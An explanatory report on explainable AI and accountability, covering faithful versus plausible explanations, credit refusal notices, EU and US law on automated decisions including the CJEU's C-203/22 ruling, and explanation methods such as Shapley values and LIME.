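# Explainable AI and accountability: testing whether explanations are true, and what expert agreement shows

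## What an AI explanation is and what accountability asks of it

Explainable AI is the branch of computer science that studies how to explain, in terms a person can follow, why an AI system produced a given output. It is needed because lenders, employers, hospitals and public agencies now use models to help make decisions about people. A model is a program that has learned from past cases to turn inputs into a score or a label. Many models combine their inputs in ways too complicated for anyone to follow by inspection, and an explanation is meant to make up for that.

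*Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017), written for a working group at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, defines an explanation as a description, in terms a human can interpret, of how a decision-maker "took a particular set of inputs and reached a particular conclusion". This is narrower than everyday usage. A bank could publish the general rules of its lending model, and an applicant would still not know what counted in her own case, because the model may refuse one person for their payment history and another for insufficient income.

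### One refusal, and what would make the reason true

Suppose a lender rejects a person's credit card application based on a model's output. The lender's letter gives the reason as "too many recent inquiries". An inquiry is a record in a credit report that a company asked to see the report, usually because the person had applied for credit there. US law requires lenders to send such letters, called adverse action notices, with the principal reasons for the refusal.

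That sentence is true only if the inquiries exist and the model received the number of inquiries and counted it against the applicant. She can order her own report, but that confirms only that the inquiries exist. If the model never received the number, the reason is false even if she has twenty inquiries on file.

Beyond that, the sentence is vague. It might mean that inquiries hurt the application more than other factors did, or that the lender would have approved it with fewer inquiries. An applicant with a recent bankruptcy might be hurt by her inquiries but still be refused without them, so the first reading can be true when the second is false. "Too many" also implies a comparison that the letter doesn't state. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US regulator for consumer finance, lets a lender compare the applicant with people who only just passed or with all applicants,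 according to *Comment for 1002.9*, its official interpretation of the rule on these notices. The lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against her, so it can write only "length of residence."

Doshi-Velez and colleagues say an explanation should answer at least one of three questions: What were the main factors in the decision? Would changing a certain factor have changed the decision? Why did two similar-looking cases get different decisions, or two different cases the same one? The applicant whose neighbour has just as many inquiries but got the card is asking the third question, and the letter does not help her answer it.

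The vagueness matters for anyone who wants to test the letter, because somebody must first settle what it claims. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, point out that only a definite claim can be accurate or inaccurate, and that a list of reasons does not specify what it claims. A reader may take it to mean that the decision depended on these factors, or that they were enough to produce it.

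### The forms an explanation takes

Explanations of single decisions come in a handful of forms.

| Form | What it gives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | A number for each input, showing its contribution to the output | A credit refusal with a large number beside "recent inquiries", a smaller one beside "card balances", and one of opposite sign beside "years in current job" |
| Heat map, or saliency map | A feature attribution drawn over an image | A chest X-ray that a model has labelled "pneumonia", with part of one lung coloured red |
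| Rationale | A selected part of the input, offered as the reason | Four words underlined in a job application that a model has rejected |
| Counterfactual explanation | What would have had to differ for the decision to be different | "With no inquiries in the past six months, you would have qualified" |
| Self-explanation | A language model's own account, in words, of why it gave an answer | A chatbot ranks a candidate last and adds that she has never managed a team |

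The credit letter is a rationale, because it names a factor without attaching a number to it. It may well have started as a feature attribution. Shanklin and colleagues describe a common way to obtain a rationale, which is to take the few features with the highest attributions and drop the values. The applicant then cannot tell whether the first reason listed accounted for nearly all of the decision or barely outweighed those the lender left out.

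*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), an opinion piece about models that process text, treats a heat map as a claim that the coloured parts of the input mattered more to the model's decision than the rest did. That claim can be wrong, though heat maps are easy to mistake for a direct picture of what the model used.

A counterfactual explanation can be true but useless to the person who receives it. Telling an applicant that the decision would have been different if they were ten years older may describe the model correctly, but it offers no recourse, meaning a change the applicant could make to alter the decision.

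Developers also use language models to turn another model's attributions into readable prose. The result looks very similar to a self-explanation but should be kept separate, because the language model is describing figures it was given. A prompt template in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) supplies the three features with the largest SHAP values, the predicted probability and the threshold for refusal, with an instruction to write a narrative tailored to the person. SHAP is a widely used attribution method in which the size of a value gives the strength of a feature's influence and the sign gives its direction. The narrative can be wrong because the figures are wrong or because the text departs from them. The template also includes the person's protected attributes, such as sex or race, although the predicting model did not use them, so the narrative could bring in facts that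 had no part in the decision.

### Post hoc explanations and interpretable models

Lenders used points-based scorecards long before they used machine learning. The lender awards points for each factor, adds them up and compares the total with a pass mark. A scorecard is an interpretable model, meaning one simple enough that its own calculation serves as the explanation. Anyone with the card and an applicant's file can see where the applicant lost points.

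A post hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure that runs after the model has given its output. The procedure typically alters the inputs, records how the output changes, and summarises the pattern. Doshi-Velez and colleagues want regulators to treat this explanation system as distinct from the AI system. In their scheme, the explanation system takes the same input as the model and makes its own prediction. It counts as locally faithful if the two predictions still match after small changes to the input, such as a change to an applicant's recorded race.

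Keeping the explanation system separate from the model is useful because a lender can answer questions about a decision without opening up the model and revealing trade secrets. But the explanation system can be wrong about the model even when the model works as its designers intended, and nothing in the letter would reveal the fault.

Jacovi and Goldberg warn that even models described as "inherently interpretable" need checking, because the description is a claim that someone has to verify before relying on it. Their example is attention, a component of neural text models that assigns weights to the words of the input. Some researchers read those weights as a built-in explanation, but later work cast doubt on that reading. A scorecard with eight factors will probably pass such a check, but one with four hundred, some of them the outputs of other models, may not be interpretable in practice.

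Self-explanations fit neither category well. The same model writes both the answer and the explanation, so no separate procedure is involved, but the explanation is itself generated text and does not show how the model computed the answer.

### What accountability requires

*Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023) quotes Doshi-Velez and colleagues, who define accountability as the ability to determine whether a decision met the procedural and substantive standards that apply to it, and to hold someone responsible if it did not. In the credit case, the 30-day deadline for a US lender to notify the applicant would be a procedural standard, and a ban on considering her race would be a substantive one.

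Political scientists define accountability in more detail. Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* describes it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. *Designing Accountable Systems* (2021) draws on Lindberg's survey of the social science literature, which adds that there must be a standard, because nobody can evaluate conduct without some idea of what is acceptable. Together, these accounts give accountability four parts: an actor, a forum, a standard, and possible consequences.

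The lender answers for the decision, since the model cannot reopen an application or pay compensation. Doshi-Velez and colleagues argue for demanding explanations from AI systems wherever the law would demand them from people, partly to stop decision-makers from "hiding" behind the software. The lender answers first to the applicant, and then to a regulator or a court if she takes the matter further.

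Accountability requires consequences, which are often missing. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), an analysis of control over advanced AI, distinguishes answerability, which a record of a decision can provide, from accountability, which also requires that the explanation could lead to correction, remediation, institutional change or sanction. If the applicant learns that inquiries counted against her and finds that half of them belong to somebody else, but cannot make the lender review its decision, she has a useful explanation but no one is accountable to her.

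Lindberg also distinguishes two grounds for sanction that other definitions often merge: failing to give an account, and the conduct that the account reveals. A lender that gives no reasons for refusing a loan can be sanctioned on the first ground, even if the refusal was sound. If it truthfully reports an unlawful reason, it has met its duty to explain but can still be sanctioned for the refusal, with its letter as evidence.

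The accuracy of the explanation matters because the forum compares the stated reason with the standard. Shanklin and colleagues describe how a creditor could disclose an innocuous reason for a denial that was actually based on a protected characteristic. The regulator would then apply the correct standard to the false reason and find nothing wrong.

Besides explanations, statistics over many decisions can support accountability. They can show that a lender approves men more often than comparable women, and some kinds of discrimination are visible only in these statistics. But Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that statistical evidence cannot be used to assign blame for a particular decision, such as the one a loan applicant receives.

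### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is faithful if it accurately reports what drove the model's output. It is plausible if people find it convincing, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg complain that researchers often confuse the two. This confusion causes much of the difficulty in judging explanations.

The CFPB gives an example of an explanation that is faithful but not plausible. If a scoring system marked an applicant down for the age of her car, the lender must give "age of automobile" as the reason, even though she may not see what her car has to do with repaying a debt.

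An explanation can also be convincing but false. Suppose the lender's model relied on the applicant's postcode, but the letter attributes the rejection to recent credit inquiries. She accepts this reason because she did apply for several cards this spring, and it fits what she knows about banks.

An explanation can mislead without anyone intending it to. Jacovi and Goldberg describe systems in which an added component, trained on explanations written by people, writes a textual explanation of the model's decision. The component learns to produce text that sounds like a good explanation, but nothing guarantees that the text matches what the model did. They then imagine a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to reflect the model's reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst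 case in that setting.

Neither plausibility nor faithfulness shows that a decision was right. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* uses the term "misleading explanation" for a plausible explanation of a wrong decision, and such an explanation may also be faithful. For example, credit inquiries may have caused a loan application to be rejected, and that reason may sound sensible, even though the inquiries all came from one week of mortgage shopping by someone who would have repaid the loan.

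Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. An explanation loses some of the model's detail by simplifying it, so Jacovi and Goldberg prefer to ask whether it is faithful enough for a given use rather than whether it is completely faithful.

### Who does the judging

Several kinds of people have to decide whether to rely on an explanation, and they differ mostly in what they can access. The affected person has the letter she received and her own records, so she can catch a wrong input but cannot rerun the model with one input changed.

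Professionals who use the system, such as doctors, caseworkers or recruiters, see the output and the explanation together and often have little time for either. A doctor may look at a heat map to check whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence, and an unfaithful map would lead the doctor to rely on the diagnosis for the wrong reasons.

An auditor with access to the model can probe it with altered cases, which the applicant cannot do. Regulators set the terms on which lenders must give reasons and can check whether those reasons were accurate. Courts usually come last, and in the United States the person complaining generally has to allege some mistake or wrongdoing before the other side owes an explanation. Anyone examining a decision months later depends on the records the operator kept. AI systems do not store information about their decisions unless someone designs them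 to, so Doshi-Velez and colleagues recommend saving the data from each decision for later reconstruction and probing.

Whoever judges an explanation, the checks have a natural order. The first is what the explanation has to establish, because a letter meant to help an applicant improve her file needs different evidence from one meant to expose discrimination. The second is the method that produced the explanation, since it limits what the explanation can claim. The third is a test of whether the explanation is faithful to the model. Only after these checks is it worth asking experts whether the explanation looks right, and their agreement proves little about faithfulness because they cannot see the model's reasoning either. The effect on the people who use the explanation needs a separate study. Further checks apply if the explanation comes from the party whose conduct is in question, or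 if a language model is describing its own decision. The results determine how far the explanation can be relied on to hold anyone to account.

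## Deciding what the explanation has to establish

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by a specialist company, Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer, identified in court papers as CK, had a good credit score, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on the case. She complained to the data protection authority, and an Austrian court later found that Dun & Bradstreet had not given her meaningful information about how it assessed her.

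CK wanted an explanation so that she could dispute the refusal. An explanation can be expected to make a decision accountable only if it is true, its reader understands it and can compare it with a standard, and somebody can act on the result.

### The four conditions, and what fails without them

*Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) uses credit scoring examples to show several ways an explanation can go wrong. In one, the lender's explanation cites "employment stability", which the model does not use. An applicant who believes the explanation might stay in a job she would rather leave, and a regulator investigating it would examine the wrong factor.

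Another of their examples is harder to classify. A lender tells a woman that she would have got the loan with a higher income, ten more years in her job and a much smaller loan. It doesn't tell her that the model would also have approved her if she were a man. The lender's explanation is true but selective. An explanation for use in a discrimination complaint therefore must not leave out any legally relevant factor.

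Applicants cannot understand a lender's explanation if only a specialist can read it. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) describes research in which lawyers saw passages of text that had been marked to show which fragments mattered most to a classifier. The lawyers, who were used to facts and chains of argument, found the markings alien. Too much detail can also prevent understanding. Martens and colleagues imagine a rejected applicant who receives a list of the 100 most important features, when an extra $200 of income would have been enough for approval.

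The third condition is easy to overlook. Suppose Dun & Bradstreet had told CK, truthfully and in plain words, that frequent changes of address lowered her rating. She could check the addresses against her own records, but without a standard for how much they should count, she could not tell whether the company gave them too much weight. That standard has to come from outside the explanation, for instance from discrimination law or the lender's published policy.

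Readers can also judge an explanation by the wrong standard. Martens and colleagues separate the question "why did the system deny me credit" from the question of why a person is not creditworthy. A faithful explanation answers only the first, and the system may rely on a factor that predicts default without causing it. An applicant who reads "changes of address" as a judgement on her reliability will argue about her character, when she should ask whether the lender is allowed to use addresses.

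Finally, somebody must be able and willing to change the decision. Górski cites the Dutch childcare benefits cases, in which opaque risk-assessment tools contributed to discrimination against families and the authorities relied on the results because "computer said so". Officials who defer to a score this way would probably still defer to it if it came with an explanation.

The person affected can tell when she has not understood a letter or when the lender ignores her appeal, but she usually cannot tell when a stated reason is false. If a false explanation is clear, refers to a recognised standard and comes with a right of appeal, she will use her appeal to contest the wrong point.

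### The case for requiring explanations

Doshi-Velez and colleagues argue from consistency with what the law already asks of people. Some philosophers reply that accuracy matters more than explainability. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, describes this position before answering it. Durán and Jongsma hold that a doctor may trust a chemotherapy dose from a medical AI system if the system is reliable, even if nobody can explain the dose. London adds that preferring explainable systems could harm patients if those systems miss more diseases. Buijsman connects this view with the philosopher John Rawls's account of imperfect procedural justice, which holds that a procedure such as a criminal trial is just if it reaches the right result often enough.

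Buijsman accepts outcomes as the test and argues that they are also a reason to provide explanations. High-stakes decisions are rarely left to a model alone, so their quality depends on what people do with its output. He cites an experiment in which Schemmer and colleagues asked people to spot deceptive hotel reviews. The participants were right 55.5% of the time without help and 53.9% of the time with advice from a system that was 86% accurate, because they usually kept their own answer when the system disagreed. People can also rely on a system too much. Dell'Acqua gave 181 professional recruiters AI assistants for judging job candidates, and those with the more accurate assistant did worse overall because they put in less effort.

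These experiments show that the quality of decisions depends on more than the model's accuracy, but not that explanations would improve those decisions. Buijsman concedes that studies of feature attributions and counterfactual explanations have found little or no benefit. He notes that participants in those studies also got no better at predicting the system's output, and infers that the explanations had not made the system understandable. That inference is reasonable, but his argument then supports providing better explanations than most people now receive.

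His argument about correcting mistakes is more useful for accountability. A person may dispute a decision because the data were wrong or incomplete, or because the reasoning was bad. To challenge the data she needs to know what the system used, but to challenge the reasoning she needs an explanation, because she may agree with every fact in the file and still reject the conclusion.

Developers also need to diagnose mistakes, and sometimes they can do so from the pattern of errors alone. Tesla's driving software once mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, and the similar shape and colour make the cause obvious. Buijsman expects most errors to be subtler. Henin and Le Métayer propose letting people suggest a different decision rule and test it against the system's own. Buijsman replies that nobody knows the exact decision boundary of an opaque model, so it is hard to say how the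 suggested rule differs or why it would be better.

Other philosophers defend giving explanations even when doing so would not change the results. Vredenburgh bases a right to explanation on "informed self-advocacy", which covers presenting one's interests, planning under a system of rules, and getting mistakes corrected. Lazar argues that AI systems create power over people, and that this power is legitimate only if those who hold it can justify it to the people subject to it. On either view, a benefits office that made perfect decisions but never explained them would still wrong its claimants.

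Buijsman wants a person to be able to explain the final decision, but he does not conclude that institutions must stop using opaque models. He advises against systems whose output is so close to the decision that a human is left to approve or reject it. On this view, a caseworker could use an opaque model to find missing documents and then decide the claim for her own reasons, but a model that recommends refusing the claim would be much harder to justify.

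### The case against relying on them

Martens and colleagues, who do not oppose explanations in principle, warn that current ones may create an "illusion of accountability" that leaves the true reasons unexamined. One cause is instability. A lender that runs an approximate SHAP calculation twice, with different random starting points, can get two different sets of important features. The reason in the applicant's letter would then depend on which run the lender kept.

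Another cause is that organisations want explanations for different purposes. Martens and colleagues list five, including winning acceptance for a system, justifying decisions to customers, and revealing erroneous reasoning so someone can correct it. Only the last requires an explanation that could embarrass the organisation. A lender that buys explanation software to reduce complaints has little reason to notice if the software hides errors.

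Górski argues that lenders explain the wrong thing. He borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, meaning how someone arrived at a conclusion, and the context of justification, meaning the reasons that support it. The parties to a case expect a judge to give the facts, the relevant law and an argument connecting them, not a record of her brain activity. Górski wants the same from a bank, along with the contract terms. A Polish court that relies on an expert witness cannot simply report the expert's conclusion, and he thinks a bank that buys a credit score should not be able to simply report the score.

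A justification of this kind is easier to understand than a list of weights, and it includes the standard. But it need not be a true account of how the model reached its decision. A bank could write a sound justification based on an applicant's income and debts when the model refused her because of her postcode, and the model would go on counting the postcode against her neighbours. Judges may also have private motives, but a higher court can examine a judgment on its stated reasons. A bank's justification has comparable force only if a person at the bank decides the application again on the reasons given, which is close to what Buijsman recommends.

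The most sweeping criticism comes from Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, a position paper with nearly fifty authors. A post hoc explanation often uses a second, simpler model to imitate an opaque one. If the imitation were perfect, they argue, the original would be an interpretable model and would need no explanation. An explanation of a truly opaque model must therefore be either partly unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness.

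That argument works against an explanation that claims to reproduce a whole model. A person who disputes one refusal needs much less. The statement "The model received your income as zero" can be completely true even if nobody understands the model. Afroogh and colleagues also direct their criticism at explanations meant to build users' trust, a goal they take from a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Accountability has a different goal, and an explanation can serve it by giving an applicant good grounds for distrust.

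They propose verification instead of post hoc explanations. Qualified experts would follow agreed protocols to test a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, then certify its performance. People could then rely on the system because it works, as they do with many medicines whose mechanism is unclear.

### What the alternatives cannot tell an individual

A refused loan applicant can't learn from a model's certified accuracy whether her own refusal was wrong. Suppose experts correctly certify that a lender's model is right in 95% of its refusals. If the lender refuses 10,000 people, about 500 of those refusals are wrong. From the certificate alone, each applicant can conclude only that she has a 5% chance of being one of the 500.

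Outcome audits compare results across groups. Buijsman discusses Krishnan's argument that access to the distribution of outcomes is enough to identify bias, and that developers can correct the bias without explaining the model. This may well be right for differences between groups. But an outcome audit does not help an applicant who was refused because of a stranger's debts, since the lender may treat every group equally and still have used the wrong person's file.

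Records are more specific to the individual case. A good record contains the data the system received, the version of the model and the name of whoever approved the decision. An applicant can find errors in the data, but the record does not show how the model combined the data.

Buijsman reaches a similar conclusion about transparency for whole systems. An agency could publish a system's goals, error rates, known biases and the effectiveness of its human oversight. This information could help people object to the system's use, but they would still find it difficult to challenge a single decision.

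What an explanation has to establish thus depends on the complaint, and for some complaints another kind of evidence is as good or better.

| The person's complaint | What the explanation has to establish | What could serve instead |
|---|---|---|
| The data about me are wrong or incomplete | Which data the model received, and their values | A copy of the decision record |
| The reasoning is bad | How those data counted in this decision | A fresh decision by a person who gives reasons |
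| The decision was discriminatory | Whether a protected characteristic, or something standing in for it, drove the output | An outcome audit, but only for the group as a whole |
| I want to qualify next time | Whether a particular change would alter the decision | Published rules, if the model is simple enough to have them |
| The system is unreliable | Very little, since one case is weak evidence | Verified performance |

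### What the law requires in the European Union

Legislators rarely use the word "faithful", so a reader has to infer from other wording whether a law requires a true explanation. The main EU and US provisions differ considerably.

| Law | Must the explanation be faithful? | Must it be understandable? | Does the law provide for a challenge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 15(1)(h) | Yes, it must describe what the company "actually applied" | Yes | Yes |
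| Consumer credit directive, Article 18(8) | By implication | Yes | Yes, through a review by the lender |
| AI Act, Article 86 | By implication | Yes | Not in the article itself |
| US Regulation B | Yes, reasons must "accurately describe" the factors | Only in part | No right to a review |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Not expressly | Yes | Yes, through correction and human review |

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. CK, who relied on this right, had won a final ruling that Dun & Bradstreet had infringed the regulation, but the Vienna court responsible for enforcing the ruling did not know what the company had to hand over. It referred the question in February 2022 to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which answered on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22.

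*Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU's press release on the judgment, says the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their personal data it used and how. The words "actually applied" mean the explanation must be faithful, because a description of how credit scoring generally works would not meet the requirement. The explanation must also enable the person to understand and challenge the decision.

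Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because it would be neither concise nor intelligible. Bird & Bird's *CJEU decision on algorithmic transparency and secret protection (CJEU C-203/22)*, a law firm's commentary, quotes the judgment's advice that companies find "simple ways" to convey the rationale or the criteria. The CJEU suggested that it could be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result, but it did not prescribe this kind of counterfactual explanation.

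Companies often answer such requests by claiming a trade secret. The CJEU ruled that the company must then give the information to the supervisory authority or the court. That body weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. National law may not contain a general rule that denies the right of access whenever a trade secret is at stake. The authority may therefore see more than the applicant does, which affects whether anyone outside the company can verify the explanation.

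The ruling is hard to reconcile with the narrower view some national courts had taken. Górski reports that an appeal court in Amsterdam required only the aggregate weights, meaning the importance of each factor across all cases, and that Austria's Federal Administrative Court took a similar position. CK needed to know how her own data counted, and aggregate weights can mislead an individual about that. In Górski's example, income carries half the weight in the model overall, but credit history may decide a particular application.

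An Austrian court applied the CJEU's guidance on 28 May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply the information (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). That was more than three years after the Vienna court referred the case to the CJEU. Few people would pursue a dispute over a €10 phone contract for so long, so a legal right to challenge can be of little practical use.

The GDPR's rules on automated decisions apply only if a decision rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. Credit agencies could once avoid these rules easily, because the agency produced the score and the lender made the decision. On 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21 on the German agency SCHUFA, the CJEU ruled that a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The agency therefore has to explain the score, and the CK judgment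 dealt with what that explanation must contain. Rijo notes that when a company relies on a contract or on consent to justify an automated decision, Article 22 also gives the person a right to human intervention, to express her view and to contest the result.

Directive 2023/2225 on consumer credit, which applies from 20 November 2026, gives EU lenders a more specific duty. Article 18(8) covers any creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data, even if a person makes the final decision. The consumer can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effects on the decision. She can also express her view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision.

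The directive does not state that the explanation must match what the model did, although an invented account would hardly be an explanation "of the assessment". Górski finds the terms vague and thinks "logic" could mean anything from the fact that the lender used AI to a set of formulas. He treats the GDPR as an important guide to interpreting the directive because their wording is similar. If courts agree, the GDPR's requirement to describe what the company actually applied will probably carry over to consumer credit.

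Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, contains a broader right to an explanation. It covers decisions that a company or agency bases on output from most of the high-risk systems the Act lists. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects and a person believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. An employer could perhaps meet the requirement to explain the system's role by writing that the software ranked the applicants and a manager chose from the top ten. The explanation of the main elements should include more, but the article does not specify how much of the model's reasoning it must cover.

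Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right, and Górski concludes that credit applicants must use the consumer credit directive instead. The article matters more for job applicants and benefit claimants, but it is uncertain when they can start relying on it. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported that month. Article 86 is in a different chapter from most of those duties, but it depends on a system being classified as high-risk, so a rejected job applicant may not be able to rely on it before December 2027.

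### What the law requires in the United States

US lenders have had to give reasons for much longer. Congress added the duty to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976, and Regulation B, which contains the detailed rules, requires the principal reasons in a refusal letter to be specific. *Reg B adverse action*, a post on a bankers' forum, reproduces the text of the rule, under which two common evasions are insufficient: that the applicant did not meet the lender's internal standards, and that she failed to reach a qualifying score.

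The CFPB's official interpretation requires the reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and a lender that uses a scoring system may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. On its face, this rule forbids the selective letter that Martens and colleagues describe, in which the lender mentions income but conceals the effect of the applicant's sex.

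Several of the more detailed rules also protect accuracy. The reasons must come from the automated score if it alone led to the refusal, or from the loan officer's assessment if the applicant passed the score and the officer then refused her. The lender also can't just repeat the key factors that lowered her credit score, which a separate law requires it to disclose, because those factors may not explain the refusal. The sample forms come with a similar warning, in an appendix that CustomsMobile reproduces. A lender that considers only references from banks must write "insufficient bank references" rather than tick the nearest box, "insufficient credit references".

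Regulation B does less to ensure that the applicant understands the reasons, since a lender can name a factor without explaining it. The CFPB adds only that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help her. The rules on these notices also give her no right to a new decision, but she can correct her credit report and apply again, or complain to a regulator.

Congress had two purposes for the notices. The first was to discourage lenders from discriminating, which, according to the legislative history quoted by Shanklin and colleagues, would happen "only if creditors know they must explain their decisions". The notice therefore has to reveal what the decision was based on. The second was to teach applicants where they fell short and let them correct errors, so the notice also has to point to the items whose correction would help most. These items can differ from the basis for the decision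 when factors affect the score only in combination, so a lender's method of computing the reasons favours one purpose or the other.

In 2022 the CFPB issued its plainest statement of this duty, a circular confirming that lenders must give accurate reasons even when they use complex algorithms. It issued another in 2023, then withdrew both in May 2025 along with much other guidance. Shanklin and colleagues note that the statute and the official interpretation remained in place. A lender therefore still cannot avoid the duty by claiming that its model is too complicated to explain.

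A larger change came in April 2026, when a final rule removed the effects test from Regulation B. Under that test, a lending practice that looked neutral could be unlawful because it harmed a protected group more than others. Lenders still may not treat applicants differently because of a protected characteristic, and they must still give reasons. Since unequal results are no longer a violation in themselves, outcome audits will probably count for less under the regulation, and more will then depend on whether lenders' stated reasons are true.

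Colorado has taken a different approach, relying mainly on disclosure and individual rights. Its governor signed Senate Bill 26-189 on 14 May 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *Colorado Enacts New ADMT Law Replacing Colorado AI Act* (2026). The law replaces a 2024 act that had required risk management and impact assessments, duties that businesses had criticized, according to Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology*. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care, education and public benefits.

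When an organisation refuses someone with the help of an automated system, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* requires it to give her, within 30 days, a plain-language description of the decision and the system's role in it. She can ask for the system's name and version and the types and sources of personal data it used. She can have inaccurate data corrected, but not opinions, predictions or scores. She can also ask for a human review, which the organisation must offer "to the extent commercially reasonable". The organisation must keep records for at least three years, and only the attorney general can enforce the law.

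The statute does not expressly entitle her to the reasons for the decision. It requires that the human reviewer have enough information to understand the principal factors behind the system's output, consider the primary evidence, and not default to that output. The organisation therefore chooses the person best placed to compare those factors with a standard. By the day the law takes effect, the attorney general must adopt rules clarifying the disclosures, and those rules could require more. Federal law already entitles a Coloradan who is refused a loan to accurate principal reasons. Unless the rules add to the statute, a Coloradan who is refused a job in 2027 will learn what part the software played and can ask for a person to review the decision.

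## Choosing a method of explanation

A lender that must explain a refusal has to compute the reasons, and two sound methods can produce different ones. Shanklin and colleagues show this with an invented applicant, whom the lender compares with someone it would approve. The applicant has four weaknesses: a short credit history, high utilisation (she has borrowed much of her credit card limit), a delinquency (a late payment) and several recent credit inquiries.

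The model's risk score is in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that a borrower will default. If the approved applicant's score is set to 0, delinquency adds 3 and inquiries add 2.5. Short history and high utilisation add 4 when they occur together, but neither adds anything alone. The refused applicant has all four, so her score is 9.5. The example has no cut-off, so we will assume that the lender refuses anyone who scores above 6. The lender's letter has room for two reasons.

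### Shapley values

Game theorists use Shapley values to divide a team's winnings among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied them to models under the name SHAP, treating the input factors as the players and the model's output as the winnings. In the credit example, the calculation starts from the approved applicant's record, switches the factors one by one to the refused applicant's values, and measures how much the score rises at each step. The rise from each factor can depend on the order of the switches, so the calculation averages it over every possible order.

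Delinquency adds 3 in every order and inquiries add 2.5. Utilisation adds nothing if it comes before short history and 4 if it comes after. Each case occurs in half of the 24 possible orders, so utilisation averages 2, as does short history. The four values sum to 9.5, and a notice that gives two reasons would list the two largest, delinquency and inquiries.

In general, the value of factor i among M factors is a sum over every set S of the other factors:

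φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S and i) − f(S) ]

Here f(S) is the score with only the factors in S switched, and |S| is the number of factors in S. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the factors in S come before i.

Lundberg and Lee prove that only this division meets three conditions. The values must add up to the model's output. A factor that is absent must get zero. If the model changes so that a factor contributes more, regardless of which other factors are present, that factor's value must not fall. These are reasonable rules for dividing a total, but they do not establish that an applicant needs this kind of explanation.

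The method also has to define what it means for a factor to be absent, because a credit model cannot score someone who has no utilisation figure. SHAP uses the model's average output over the values the missing factor might take. A common shortcut treats the factors as independent, which can create borrowers who could not exist, such as one whose utilisation does not equal their balance divided by their limit. For this reason, *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) keeps balance, limit and utilisation together.

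Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) avoid the averaging by using a single approved record as the reference, in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, a paper from the US bank Wells Fargo. The version they use, Baseline Shapley, gave the values above. It needs only the model's scores for mixtures of the applicant's record and the approved one, so it takes 4 scores for two factors, 8 for three and 16 for the four in the example.

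But someone has to choose the reference. Nair and colleagues report that lenders commonly use values at or near the best possible, and the example in their paper uses the 75th percentile of each factor. Shanklin and colleagues prefer a reference close to the approval line, because the notice has to explain why the lender refused the applicant rather than approved her.

The choice of reference group can change which factor appears to be the main reason for a decision. Sudjianto and Burakov simulated an applicant with a recent serious delinquency and utilisation of 53%. When she was compared with a broad sample of applicants who had just passed, her delinquency contributed most to the gap in scores. When the same model compared her with passing applicants whose payment histories were more like hers, and whose utilisation averaged 27%, revolving credit (her card borrowing) contributed most.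 A Shapley value therefore describes a factor's contribution to the gap between two records or groups, and readers can't interpret it without knowing the reference.

The value also does not measure how much a factor reveals about the risk of default. Sudjianto and Burakov point out that once a lender knows about late payments and inquiries, credit utilisation may add little information, even if it strongly affects the model's score.

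### Local approximation with LIME

LIME, a method from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, fits a simple model to the complicated one in the neighbourhood of a single case. For a text, it works as follows:

1. Delete words at random to make many altered copies of the text.
2. Run the model on each copy and record its output.
3. Give more weight to the copies that are most like the original.
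4. Fit a weighted sum of a few words to those outputs, and present the weights as the explanation.

A LIME explanation is a weighted sum meant to approximate how the model behaves on inputs close to the one being explained. Such an explanation can be enough to expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it classified 94% of new examples correctly. For one message, LIME gave weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism.

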